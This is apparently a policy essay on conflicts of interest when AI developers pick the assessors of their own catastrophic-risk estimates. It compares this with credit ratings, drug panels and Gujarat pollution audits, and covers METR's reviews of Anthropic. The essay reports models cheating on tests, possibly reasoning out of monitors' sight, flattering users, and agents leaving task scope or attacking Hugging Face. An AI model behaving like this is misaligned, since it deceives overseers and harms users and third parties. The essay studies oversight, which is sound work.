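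Pham-Kanter's results give some reason to prefer assessors who work for several rival developers over those who depend on one. Barring evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another, as has been proposed, would create the exclusive ties that look most worrying in the drug data. An assessor who also sits on a developer's advisory board deserves particular suspicion.

Lurie's finding that financial ties never reversed a vote is less reassuring for AI than for drugs. A typical drug committee had about nine members and four voting consultants, and a few slightly biased people rarely change the result of a majority vote. A developer that relies on one assessor, or on the average of three estimates, lacks this protection because any one person's bias shifts the final estimate.

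The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI risk estimates. Drug advisers answer yes or no about products that thousands of people have already taken, while an AI assessor may have to choose between risk estimates of 0.02% and 2% with no past cases to count. This leaves more room for her financial ties and her general views about AI to influence her. The drug studies also did not examine ties that favour the higher estimate, such as grants from donors worried about catastrophe.

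AI also lacks a body like the FDA to review the experts' advice. After the 2005 panel voted to keep Bextra on the market, FDA officials who had not chosen the company's evidence and earned nothing from the drug's sales could re-examine the data and reach a different decision.

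## What AI releases show so far about developers' own estimates

Evidence from bonds and drugs makes a similar bias in AI plausible, but only evidence from AI releases can show whether it exists. Few developers have let outsiders check the reasoning behind a risk estimate and publish their findings. The fullest record concerns Anthropic, whose risk arguments METR reviewed five times between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first three reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found faults in Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

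### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or copying themselves outside the company. METR accepted this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's main doubt was whether Opus 4 could reason about misbehaving without writing it down where monitors would see it.

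An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The numbers fell largely because Anthropic improved its argument, and Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) confirms that the company made edits in response to reviewers. Such improvements are a benefit of outside review, but they make developers' unaided judgment harder to study, because the public sees the argument only after reviewers have helped improve it. METR also took many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and acknowledged that a determined developer could have gamed the process.

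In March 2026, METR reviewed the same kind of argument for Claude Opus 4.6 and worried that the model could recognise tests and behave better in them. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's tests had missed some bad behaviour, they might have missed more.

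One error in that report probably made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic had said that the model was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work, but later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

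### The survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review covered a different danger, that AI could take over scientific research and speed it up so much that people lose control of the results. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

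Anthropic had two sets of internal tests for whether a model could match an entry-level researcher. On most tasks in the first set, Opus 4.6 came close to the highest score the tests could measure. On the second set, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to rule out the ability if a model scored below 0.6, a threshold the tests' designer had set by judgment. Anthropic reported both results but could no longer use either to rule out the ability, so it based its argument mainly on a staff survey.

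In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether, with better software and tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then followed up with the five who thought it likely or already possible. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. In the risk report, Anthropic stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

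METR thought the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been zero out of 16. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

The follow-up could also have lowered the count. METR worried that staff might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. Rechecking only the worrying answers biases the count even when nobody feels pressure. Suppose four of the 16 really think the model could replace a researcher, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then answer yes and ten answer no. If the company rechecks only the six,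 three correct themselves and the count drops to three. The person who wrongly answered no is not asked again, so the final count is one too low.

METR also criticised the survey's wording. Anthropic told staff in the title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, a higher level in the company's scheme for matching safeguards to danger. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

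METR doubted that people can judge how much AI helps with their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would overrate the model, so the trial is a reason to distrust the survey but not to think its answers were too low.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing any researcher, for example if it ran every experiment while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

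METR then asked for more detail and found a mistake in the count. One of the five employees whom Anthropic had contacted again never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR's own March review had stated that all five changed their answers, so an outside assessor had initially missed the mistake too.

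METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not support its risk estimate, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the estimate based on that evidence alone. Based on its own tests, and on months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field, METR agreed that the risk was very low. As in March, some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

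### Two versions of the May review

METR gave Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April. In the original, METR assessed the risk report as it then stood. For the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, and so dropped two criticisms. One was about the miscounted answer, which METR had classed as a significant issue. The other, a minor one, was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the tool improvements the survey asked about.

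The two versions reach the same verdict but give different impressions of how careful Anthropic was. The original reports a significant problem with how the company presented its evidence. The updated version reports no problem and explains the change in a footnote and an appendix. METR published both and recommends the original (METR, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed either version but allowed both to appear without redactions.

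If METR had published only the updated version, most readers would have seen a corrected report and a review that found nothing wrong with the presentation. Anyone studying bias needs the uncorrected version too, just as readers of a medical trial need to know how it originally defined success.

### Selection without proof of intent

Anthropic chose which evidence to rely on, which employees to question again and how to summarise their answers. All three choices made the risk look lower. In its argument, Anthropic also gave the employee survey more weight than a test score that had crossed the company's own threshold. Griffin and Tang found a similar pattern in ratings of mortgage securities, where analysts' adjustments to their model usually made the securities look safer.

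METR was reviewing a claim of safety, so it had most reason to look for mistakes that understated the danger, which weakens the comparison. The flawed side-task experiment had overstated the danger. Nobody has counted the errors in both directions across a developer's reports, so a few errors in the same direction could be due to chance.

The reviews reveal little about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic had published the five worrying answers in its system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. It also gave METR the survey questions, told it about the missing answer, and let it publish the criticism. A company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to have done all this. But the same survey and summary could have resulted from sincere confidence that the five employees had misunderstood, a rush to finish the report, or a wish to keep selling the model.

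Anthropic's estimate of "very low" may have been right. METR showed that Anthropic's evidence could not justify it, which is a serious fault in a process that decides whether to release dangerous technology. But METR would have needed a better estimate that was higher to show that Anthropic's was biased, and its own was also "very low".

Anthropic's later report is some evidence against a steady bias towards reassurance. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still have supported "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low". It is hard to tell whether that was a change, because the February report had called the same risk "low" in one paragraph and "very low" in another,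 a confusion that numerical estimates would have avoided.

The August report also changed what some estimates were measured against. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A developer that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it has another way to keep a release within its limits, even if every estimate is accurate, though the new wording may describe the real danger better. Anthropic's trustees could have ordered an outside review of the report but had not done so when it appeared, an omission that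 thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, said he would correct next time.

### Evidence from matters other than catastrophe

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite concerns from some expert testers. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could have confirmed the testers' concerns.

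OpenAI gave the favourable measurements more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update. Three days later it began withdrawing the update and called its decision wrong. It also promised to block future launches over concerns about behaviour, even when the measurements looked good.

This mistake concerned a chatbot's manners and its effects on users, so it is not direct evidence about estimates of catastrophic risk, though it shows how a developer can discount a warning because it is hard to measure. However, the case is public because the launch went badly. If testers often have vague doubts and most of those launches turn out well, ignoring the doubts may usually be reasonable.

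The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by votes from people who compare anonymous answers from two models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large companies could test many versions there privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

If 27 versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would typically land about two standard errors above its true level by luck, or 20 points if the standard error were ten. Meta's versions differed, so the top scorer may also have been a real improvement. The site's operators disputed the paper's criticisms, saying that their testing policy was public and that new votes after a release correct a lucky score.

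Chatbot Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, so this study also doesn't concern catastrophic risk. Developers want a high score there, whereas they want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. But the study is direct evidence that AI companies will test many versions and publish selectively when the rules allow it and the result affects their reputation.

Comparisons of developers' results with outsiders' results remain rare, and most concern subjects other than risk. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. Much of the gap may have come from differences in model version, computing power and the set of problems used, so two parties can report very different numbers without either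 being dishonest.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compares what developers and outsiders report, using 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations from after release. Developers wrote little about subjects such as bias and environmental impact, and their coverage of some of these had declined. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more rigorously, but only the developers could say where their training data came from or what training had cost. The study found that developers leave subjects out, not that they underestimate the risks they do report.

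A closer test would compare a developer's estimate of a catastrophic risk with an independent estimate of the same risk. METR took a step towards this in early 2026, when it independently assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewing a company's argument shows whether the company has justified its estimate. An independent assessment can also show whether the estimate is too high or too low, provided the company and the assessor both put numbers on the same risk.

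### When OpenAI reached unwelcome conclusions

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is the best-known case of a developer reaching an alarming conclusion about its own model. It followed a costly pause in much of the work on Astra. OpenAI gave this rating when it could have kept testing until it had an excuse for a lower one, which suggests that developers do not always interpret doubtful evidence in favour of a release.

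But the rating covered only what Astra could do, and OpenAI released the model because it judged the safeguards good enough. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and only a small group can use the model's full abilities. To find out whether OpenAI underestimates risk, an observer would need to examine its judgment of those safeguards, since that judgment allowed it to sell the model.

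A Critical rating may also have helped OpenAI commercially, because a company that defends banks or power stations from hackers might want the model with the strongest cyber abilities. Outside testers can check within weeks whether a model finds unknown flaws in software, so a rating that was too low could soon have embarrassed OpenAI in a way that too low an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would not.

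The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). OpenAI gave up revenue and time because of bad results from its own tests, without a regulator ordering it to stop.

One cancelled release is weak evidence of a company's usual standard. Suppose a neutral developer would cancel one release in ten, and a developer biased towards release would cancel one in 30. An observer who first thought the two equally likely, then saw exactly one cancellation in ten planned releases, should put the chance that the developer is neutral at only about 61%. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after it revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another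 incident would have done the company unusual harm. Even a biased developer would stop a model with obvious faults. The bias would matter most for a model that only just failed, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how far GPT-6.1 Astra was from passing.

### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his claim that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

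Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That number came from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

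OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to address it, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

California's most relevant allegation is that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the state proved that staff privately thought the risk was much higher than the company said in public, this would resemble the banks that charged risky borrowers more while reporting low risk to regulators. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages and drafts. These may provide evidence,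 for either side, that no voluntary review has obtained.

### A record that could settle the question

A register of the outside estimates a developer requests would leave out the judgments of its own staff, which the developer can also discard. The Opus 4.6 survey is an example of what a fuller record would have to include.

| What the developer would record | When | What it would have shown for Opus 4.6 |
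|---|---|---|
| The question and the possible answers | Before asking anyone | No answer lower than "below 50%" |
| Everyone's first answer | On arrival | 11 unlikely, three likely, two already possible |
| Each later change, with the reason and who asked for it | When it happens | Follow-ups only with the five worrying answers; four changed and one unclear |
| Evidence given less weight, with the reason | Before the release decision | A score of 0.613 against a limit of 0.6 |
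| The estimate used | At the release decision | "Very low" |

The record would have to cover every release, including uneventful ones. Otherwise researchers would mostly study decisions that went wrong, as with GPT-4o, or those a company was proud of. An outside body could hold the confidential parts until publishing them could no longer help attackers or competitors.

If the developer discarded 20 estimates in separate decisions, and each was equally likely to be higher or lower than the one it used, 15 or more would be higher only about 2% of the time. Such a result would not prove bias, because the high estimates might have contained more mistakes. To check that, experts could read the reasons for each exclusion with the numbers hidden and say whether they would have excluded the estimate. If they would have kept many of the high estimates and few of the low ones, the developer was probably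 applying a stricter standard to high estimates.

A record of discarded estimates could also clear a developer, by showing that its staff discarded high and low estimates equally often and for reasons that outsiders accept. No major developer has published such a record, so the evidence from AI releases supports a narrower claim than the evidence from banks. Developers have sometimes relied on reassuring evidence that could not support their conclusions, but nobody has measured whether their estimates of catastrophic risk are too low.

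## Does taking the choice away work, and who would be independent?

Even if developers' risk estimates prove too low, giving the choice to someone else will help only if the new chooser picks more accurate estimates. Nobody has tested this with AI risk. The closest test was in Gujarat, India, where economists changed who chose and paid the people measuring factory pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

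Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit, for which a private firm visits three times to measure wastewater and chimney emissions. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The rules included some protections that people now propose for AI assessors. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for a false report, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one would have cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

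Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from colleges that never competed for these audits then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

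The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and most of their readings fell just below it. The engineers found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. At plants under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80%. Some cheating continued, since auditors there still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the particle limit.

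Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them at random than at plants that had chosen and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

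The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains this. In over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, officials threatened to close it or cut off its power, but they did so in less than 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. Honest reports changed behaviour where someone was likely to act on them. An AI developer that nobody can stop from releasing a model would have about as little to fear from an honest assessor as a plant slightly over the limit.

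Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of their changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random. They also argue that the changes depended on each other. If nobody had repeated the readings, a plant could have bribed its randomly assigned auditor. If plants had kept the choice of auditor, one with a reputation for leniency would have won more work, even with some re-inspection. An auditor paid less than the tests cost would have had a reason to skip them.

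Most plans for AI include only part of this package. The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would choose and pay the assessors, but their plan includes no surprise repeat checks or pay for accuracy. The Gujarat experiment is therefore weaker evidence for their plan than it first appears.

Pollution is also much easier to check than the risk of catastrophe. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the gas again, but nobody can measure a 0.08% chance of catastrophe. Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false. Drawing assessors by lot removes a reason to lie, but it would not correct someone who sincerely underestimates the danger.

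### Why bond sellers still choose their raters

After the 2008 crisis, the US Senate voted to stop sellers of complicated securities from choosing who rated them. Senator Al Franken's amendment would have had a public utility or an industry self-regulator assign a rating agency to give each new security its first rating.

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, was weaker. Section 939F required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to study the idea first. The SEC then had to set up the Senate's system unless it decided that another system would serve the public better (U.S. Code, 2010). Congress set no deadline for that second step.

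SEC staff published the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012, and the commissioners expressed no view on it. The law firm Orrick summarised its three options: assign the raters, pay them differently, or strengthen an existing programme that gives agencies the seller has not hired the information they need to publish their own ratings. The staff recommended a public discussion as the next step, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that they wanted more research before a decision. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 and adopted other rules for rating agencies in 2014, but it never assigned a rater.

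Opponents of the plan made serious arguments that a rating agency with guaranteed work might have less reason to do it well, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement. But the SEC never had to show that these problems were worse than the existing conflict of interest, because it could leave the system alone by continuing to study it. A law on AI assessors could avoid this by making random assignment start on a fixed date unless the regulator adopts something better.

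The European Union instead limited how long a rating agency could keep a client. Under a 2013 regulation, most agencies must stop rating new re-securitisations (securities built out of other securities, as many CDOs were) from the same originator after four years. Banks sold few of these after the crisis, so the rule has been tested little in practice. The seller also chooses the next agency, so that agency has the same reason to please the seller. Gujarat's three-year limit also left the choice to the plants, and it did not prevent false reports.

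American insurance regulators have tried letting companies keep the choice while allowing officials to reject the result. Insurers must hold more capital against riskier investments, and regulators usually measure the risk by a credit rating. Many of these ratings are now private, meaning the agency shows them only to the seller and a few investors. In August 2024 a committee of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, voted to let its staff challenge ratings they thought too optimistic. Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* gave the planned start as January 2026.

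*How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes how NAIC staff review a rating they doubt. They ask the insurer for information and make their own assessment. If their grade differs from the original by at least three notches, about the distance from A to BBB, a group of regulators hears both sides and votes on whether to reject the rating. The regulators expect to do this only in the most egregious cases. KBRA, a rating agency whose ratings the regulators could challenge, wrote in 2026 that the start of the process had been delayed.

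If the regulators reject a rating, the insurer may use another agency's rating of the same security, where one exists. An insurer with two generous ratings could therefore lose one and be no worse off. The regulators are also working on a broader plan to vet the agencies, which insurers and the agencies oppose. One critic quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (2026) called the plan "unchecked discretion" because it did not define what would trigger a penalty.

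A similar rule for AI might let officials overrule a developer's risk estimate only if their own was at least ten times higher. They could then overrule a developer that relied on an estimate of 0.08% when theirs was 2%. But if the risk limit were 0.1%, a developer could still release a model on an estimate of 0.05% when officials put the risk at 0.4%, four times the limit. The margin would protect developers from being overruled over minor disagreements, but it would also let them choose the most favourable estimate within it.

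### Assessors with ties of their own

Whoever takes over the choice of risk estimates still has to find people to make them. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the present group of assessors is "not robust enough". A few organisations do much of the assessing. METR's *Updates* list seven assessments of Anthropic's models, monitoring systems or risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026, and METR also assesses OpenAI.

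Assessors also recruit from the companies they assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include former Anthropic employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros*. Barnes has said that METR needs people who understand the newest safety research, so it competes with developers for them. Experienced staff could therefore assess former colleagues and possible future employers.

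Many people who leave a developer still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so an assessor may profit from a release even if she doesn't want to. Barnes wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She had also signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, although she later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to stay out of its evaluation.

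The assessors disagree about fees. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the developers' models, in large amounts that would be expensive to replace. Apollo Research generally charges the market price, because it thinks evaluators should earn a fair fee until there is a better way to fund them. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Readers can easily see a fee, but Apollo may want the next contract. METR has less to lose from an unfavourable report, although it does have to keep its donors.

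In September 2026 a post on X with nearly five million views accused METR of depending on one donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and said he had a stake in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz confirmed that his family's foundation holds Anthropic shares and said he gets no personal benefit from them. Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation.

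The link from those shares to METR is unproven. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures (the Moskovitz family's main foundation) nor Coefficient Giving (the grantmaker that works closely with it). However, METR doesn't name every donor, and its list includes funds that pool money from many people. An indirect contribution is possible, and only a fuller list could rule it out.

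Other links are easier to confirm. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky has publicly disclosed both the marriage and her shares. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. Epoch measures what models can do, so a board might well want its help. A board that barred every assessor with a donor close to Anthropic would lose some of the most experienced organisations in the field.

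Accenture's tie to Anthropic is commercial. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report on Anthropic could therefore embarrass Accenture as a customer and lose it a contract. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, announced in April 2025 that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had joined its $50 million funding round. The drug studies found conflicting evidence on whether ties to a competitor bias an expert.

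Some sceptics worry more that assessors will exaggerate the danger. Many assessors took their jobs because they fear a catastrophe, their donors often share that fear, and a frightening finding may help them raise money. Several funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and whose members often worry about AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Such ties might lead an assessor to understate Anthropic's risks, whereas fear of AI might lead an assessor to overstate them, and the same assessor could have both biases.

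METR's record gives some reason to doubt that it usually exaggerates risk. It agreed with Anthropic's "very low" estimates in its first three reviews, and AI slowed down the programmers in its trial. But these cases can't rule out a bias in either direction, because nobody knows the true risk.

An assessor can also end up with a high estimate because a developer withholds evidence. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says assessors can then either assume the worst or make a best guess. A best guess lets a company with unusually bad practices gain by hiding them, but if assessors assume the worst, outsiders can't take the estimate at face value and the company's own staff may dismiss it. He says, for example, that some people at Google DeepMind found the website AI Lab Watch less credible after it gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little. An assessor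 could avoid some of these problems by publishing both her best guess and the higher figure she would use until the developer supplied the missing evidence.

Shlegeris also says that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing for Redwood but would not threaten its survival. This kind of independence is useful, and a board could check for it by asking each assessor what she would lose if a particular company, donor or official never worked with her again.

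### Can a public body stay independent?

A public board with its own budget would not need donors, but developers would try to influence it. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a release can lobby heavily over an appointment that most voters never hear about, and it has information that officials need. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often capture their regulators for reasons like these.

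State and federal officials take turns examining many of the same American banks on a schedule the banks do not choose, which makes it possible to test whether public examiners agree. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. Public officials can therefore differ systematically even when they have no obvious private interest. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals could lean towards low risk estimates for a similar reason to the state examiners' concern for the local economy.

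A new government can also replace the experts, as Kennedy did with the vaccine advisers. A president who wanted faster releases could appoint board members who consider the danger trivial, and one who wanted a halt could appoint members who consider it severe. Fixed, overlapping terms would slow the turnover, but only if the president can't dismiss members early. Letting several institutions appoint members would help too, although a party that controls all of them could still choose the whole board.

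The risk of capture does not make developers better than a board at choosing risk estimates. OpenAI's executives have a stake in every OpenAI release, whereas a board's bias may change with its members, and a court can review the board's decisions. But a captured board could do more damage than one biased company, because it would choose the estimates for the whole industry and its approval would make a low estimate look neutral.

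### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Prevents | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel | One group of like-minded assessors deciding alone | Who appoints the member in the middle |
| Published dissents | A board hiding an estimate after hearing it | A board appointing nobody likely to dissent |
| Scoring against outcomes | Repeated errors about frequent events | Errors about catastrophes |
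| Random assignment | Choosing an assessor for her known views | Who gets into the pool |

Because complete independence is rare, a board could try to balance its assessors' ties. Suppose two assessors who used to work for developers estimate a model's risk at 0.02% and 0.05%, and two whose donors fear catastrophe estimate it at 1% and 3%. If a fifth assessor joins and the panel uses the median, any estimate that assessor gives between 0.05% and 1% becomes the panel's estimate. With a risk limit of 0.1%, whoever appoints the fifth assessor can decide whether the developer may release the model. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator and those two agree on a third. AI assessors could be chosen the same way, but someone would still have to decide who represents the public.

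A published dissent gives the outvoted member some influence. If four members put the risk at 0.05% and the fifth puts it at 2%, readers can examine her reasons, and later boards can return to them if events support her. Dissents also make stacking a panel less useful, unless the stacking is so thorough that nobody disagrees. They take little effort to publish, so a board could require them alongside any other safeguards. But if part of the evidence is secret, the dissenter may have to leave out her best argument.

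Paying assessors for accuracy, as the Gujarat bonuses did, is a weak incentive when the risk is a rare catastrophe, though it seems the most objective remedy. Suppose a fund promises an assessor $1 million for each model, minus $1 million times the square of her error, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. If the true risk is 2% and she reports 0.02%, she earns about $400 more than she would by reporting the truth in the 98% of cases where nothing happens, and loses only $392 on average across all cases. Any hope of future work from the developer would easily outweigh that average loss.

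A formula that penalized confident mistakes more heavily would raise the expected loss, but the low estimate would still score better whenever no catastrophe followed. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of getting through 34 releases without a catastrophe would be about even. Throughout such a run, an assessor who always said 0.02% would have the best record in the field.

Scoring assessors on frequent events, such as AI agents going outside the systems they are allowed to use, would expose carelessness and some kinds of bias. But someone who predicts these events well may still misjudge whether a model would help someone make a pandemic virus, because that also depends on laboratories, criminals and luck.

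### A pilot that could settle more of the question

Comparing a developer's chosen assessor with one assigned at random would show whether their estimates differ, but not whose are more accurate. A better pilot would use claims that someone can check, as the Gujarat researchers did. Developers' risk reports contain many such claims, for example that a safeguard withstands two days of attack by experts or that monitoring catches 95% of planted sabotage.

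Over a year, the organisers could draw 360 such claims at random from six developers' reports, so that no company could submit only easy ones. A lottery would put each claim in one of four groups:

| | Developer pays | Common fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses the assessor** | 90 claims | 90 claims |
| **Lottery chooses the assessor** | 90 claims | 90 claims |

Assessors in every group would have the same access, and each would estimate the probability that the claim was true. A separate team would then retest every claim without knowing who had assessed it. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this design would separate the effect of choosing an assessor from the effect of paying her.

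Around 40 independent claims in each group would probably be enough for the pilot to detect an effect as large as the one in Gujarat, where false approvals fell from 29% of readings to about 5%. In practice, the pilot would need more, because claims about the same model tend to fail together. To detect a fall from only 10% to 5%, it would need over 400 in each group.

The organisers would have to count how often assessors reject true claims as well as how often they approve false ones. If assessors drawn by lot approved fewer false claims but rejected many more true ones, they might only be stricter, in which case the lottery would have replaced a bias towards release with a bias towards delay. If they made fewer mistakes of both kinds, choosing assessors independently would have improved the estimates.

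The assessors could also estimate each model's risk of catastrophe. Nobody could score those estimates, but they would show whether the assessors who approved the most false claims also gave the lowest estimates. If so, that would be a good reason to distrust those estimates too.
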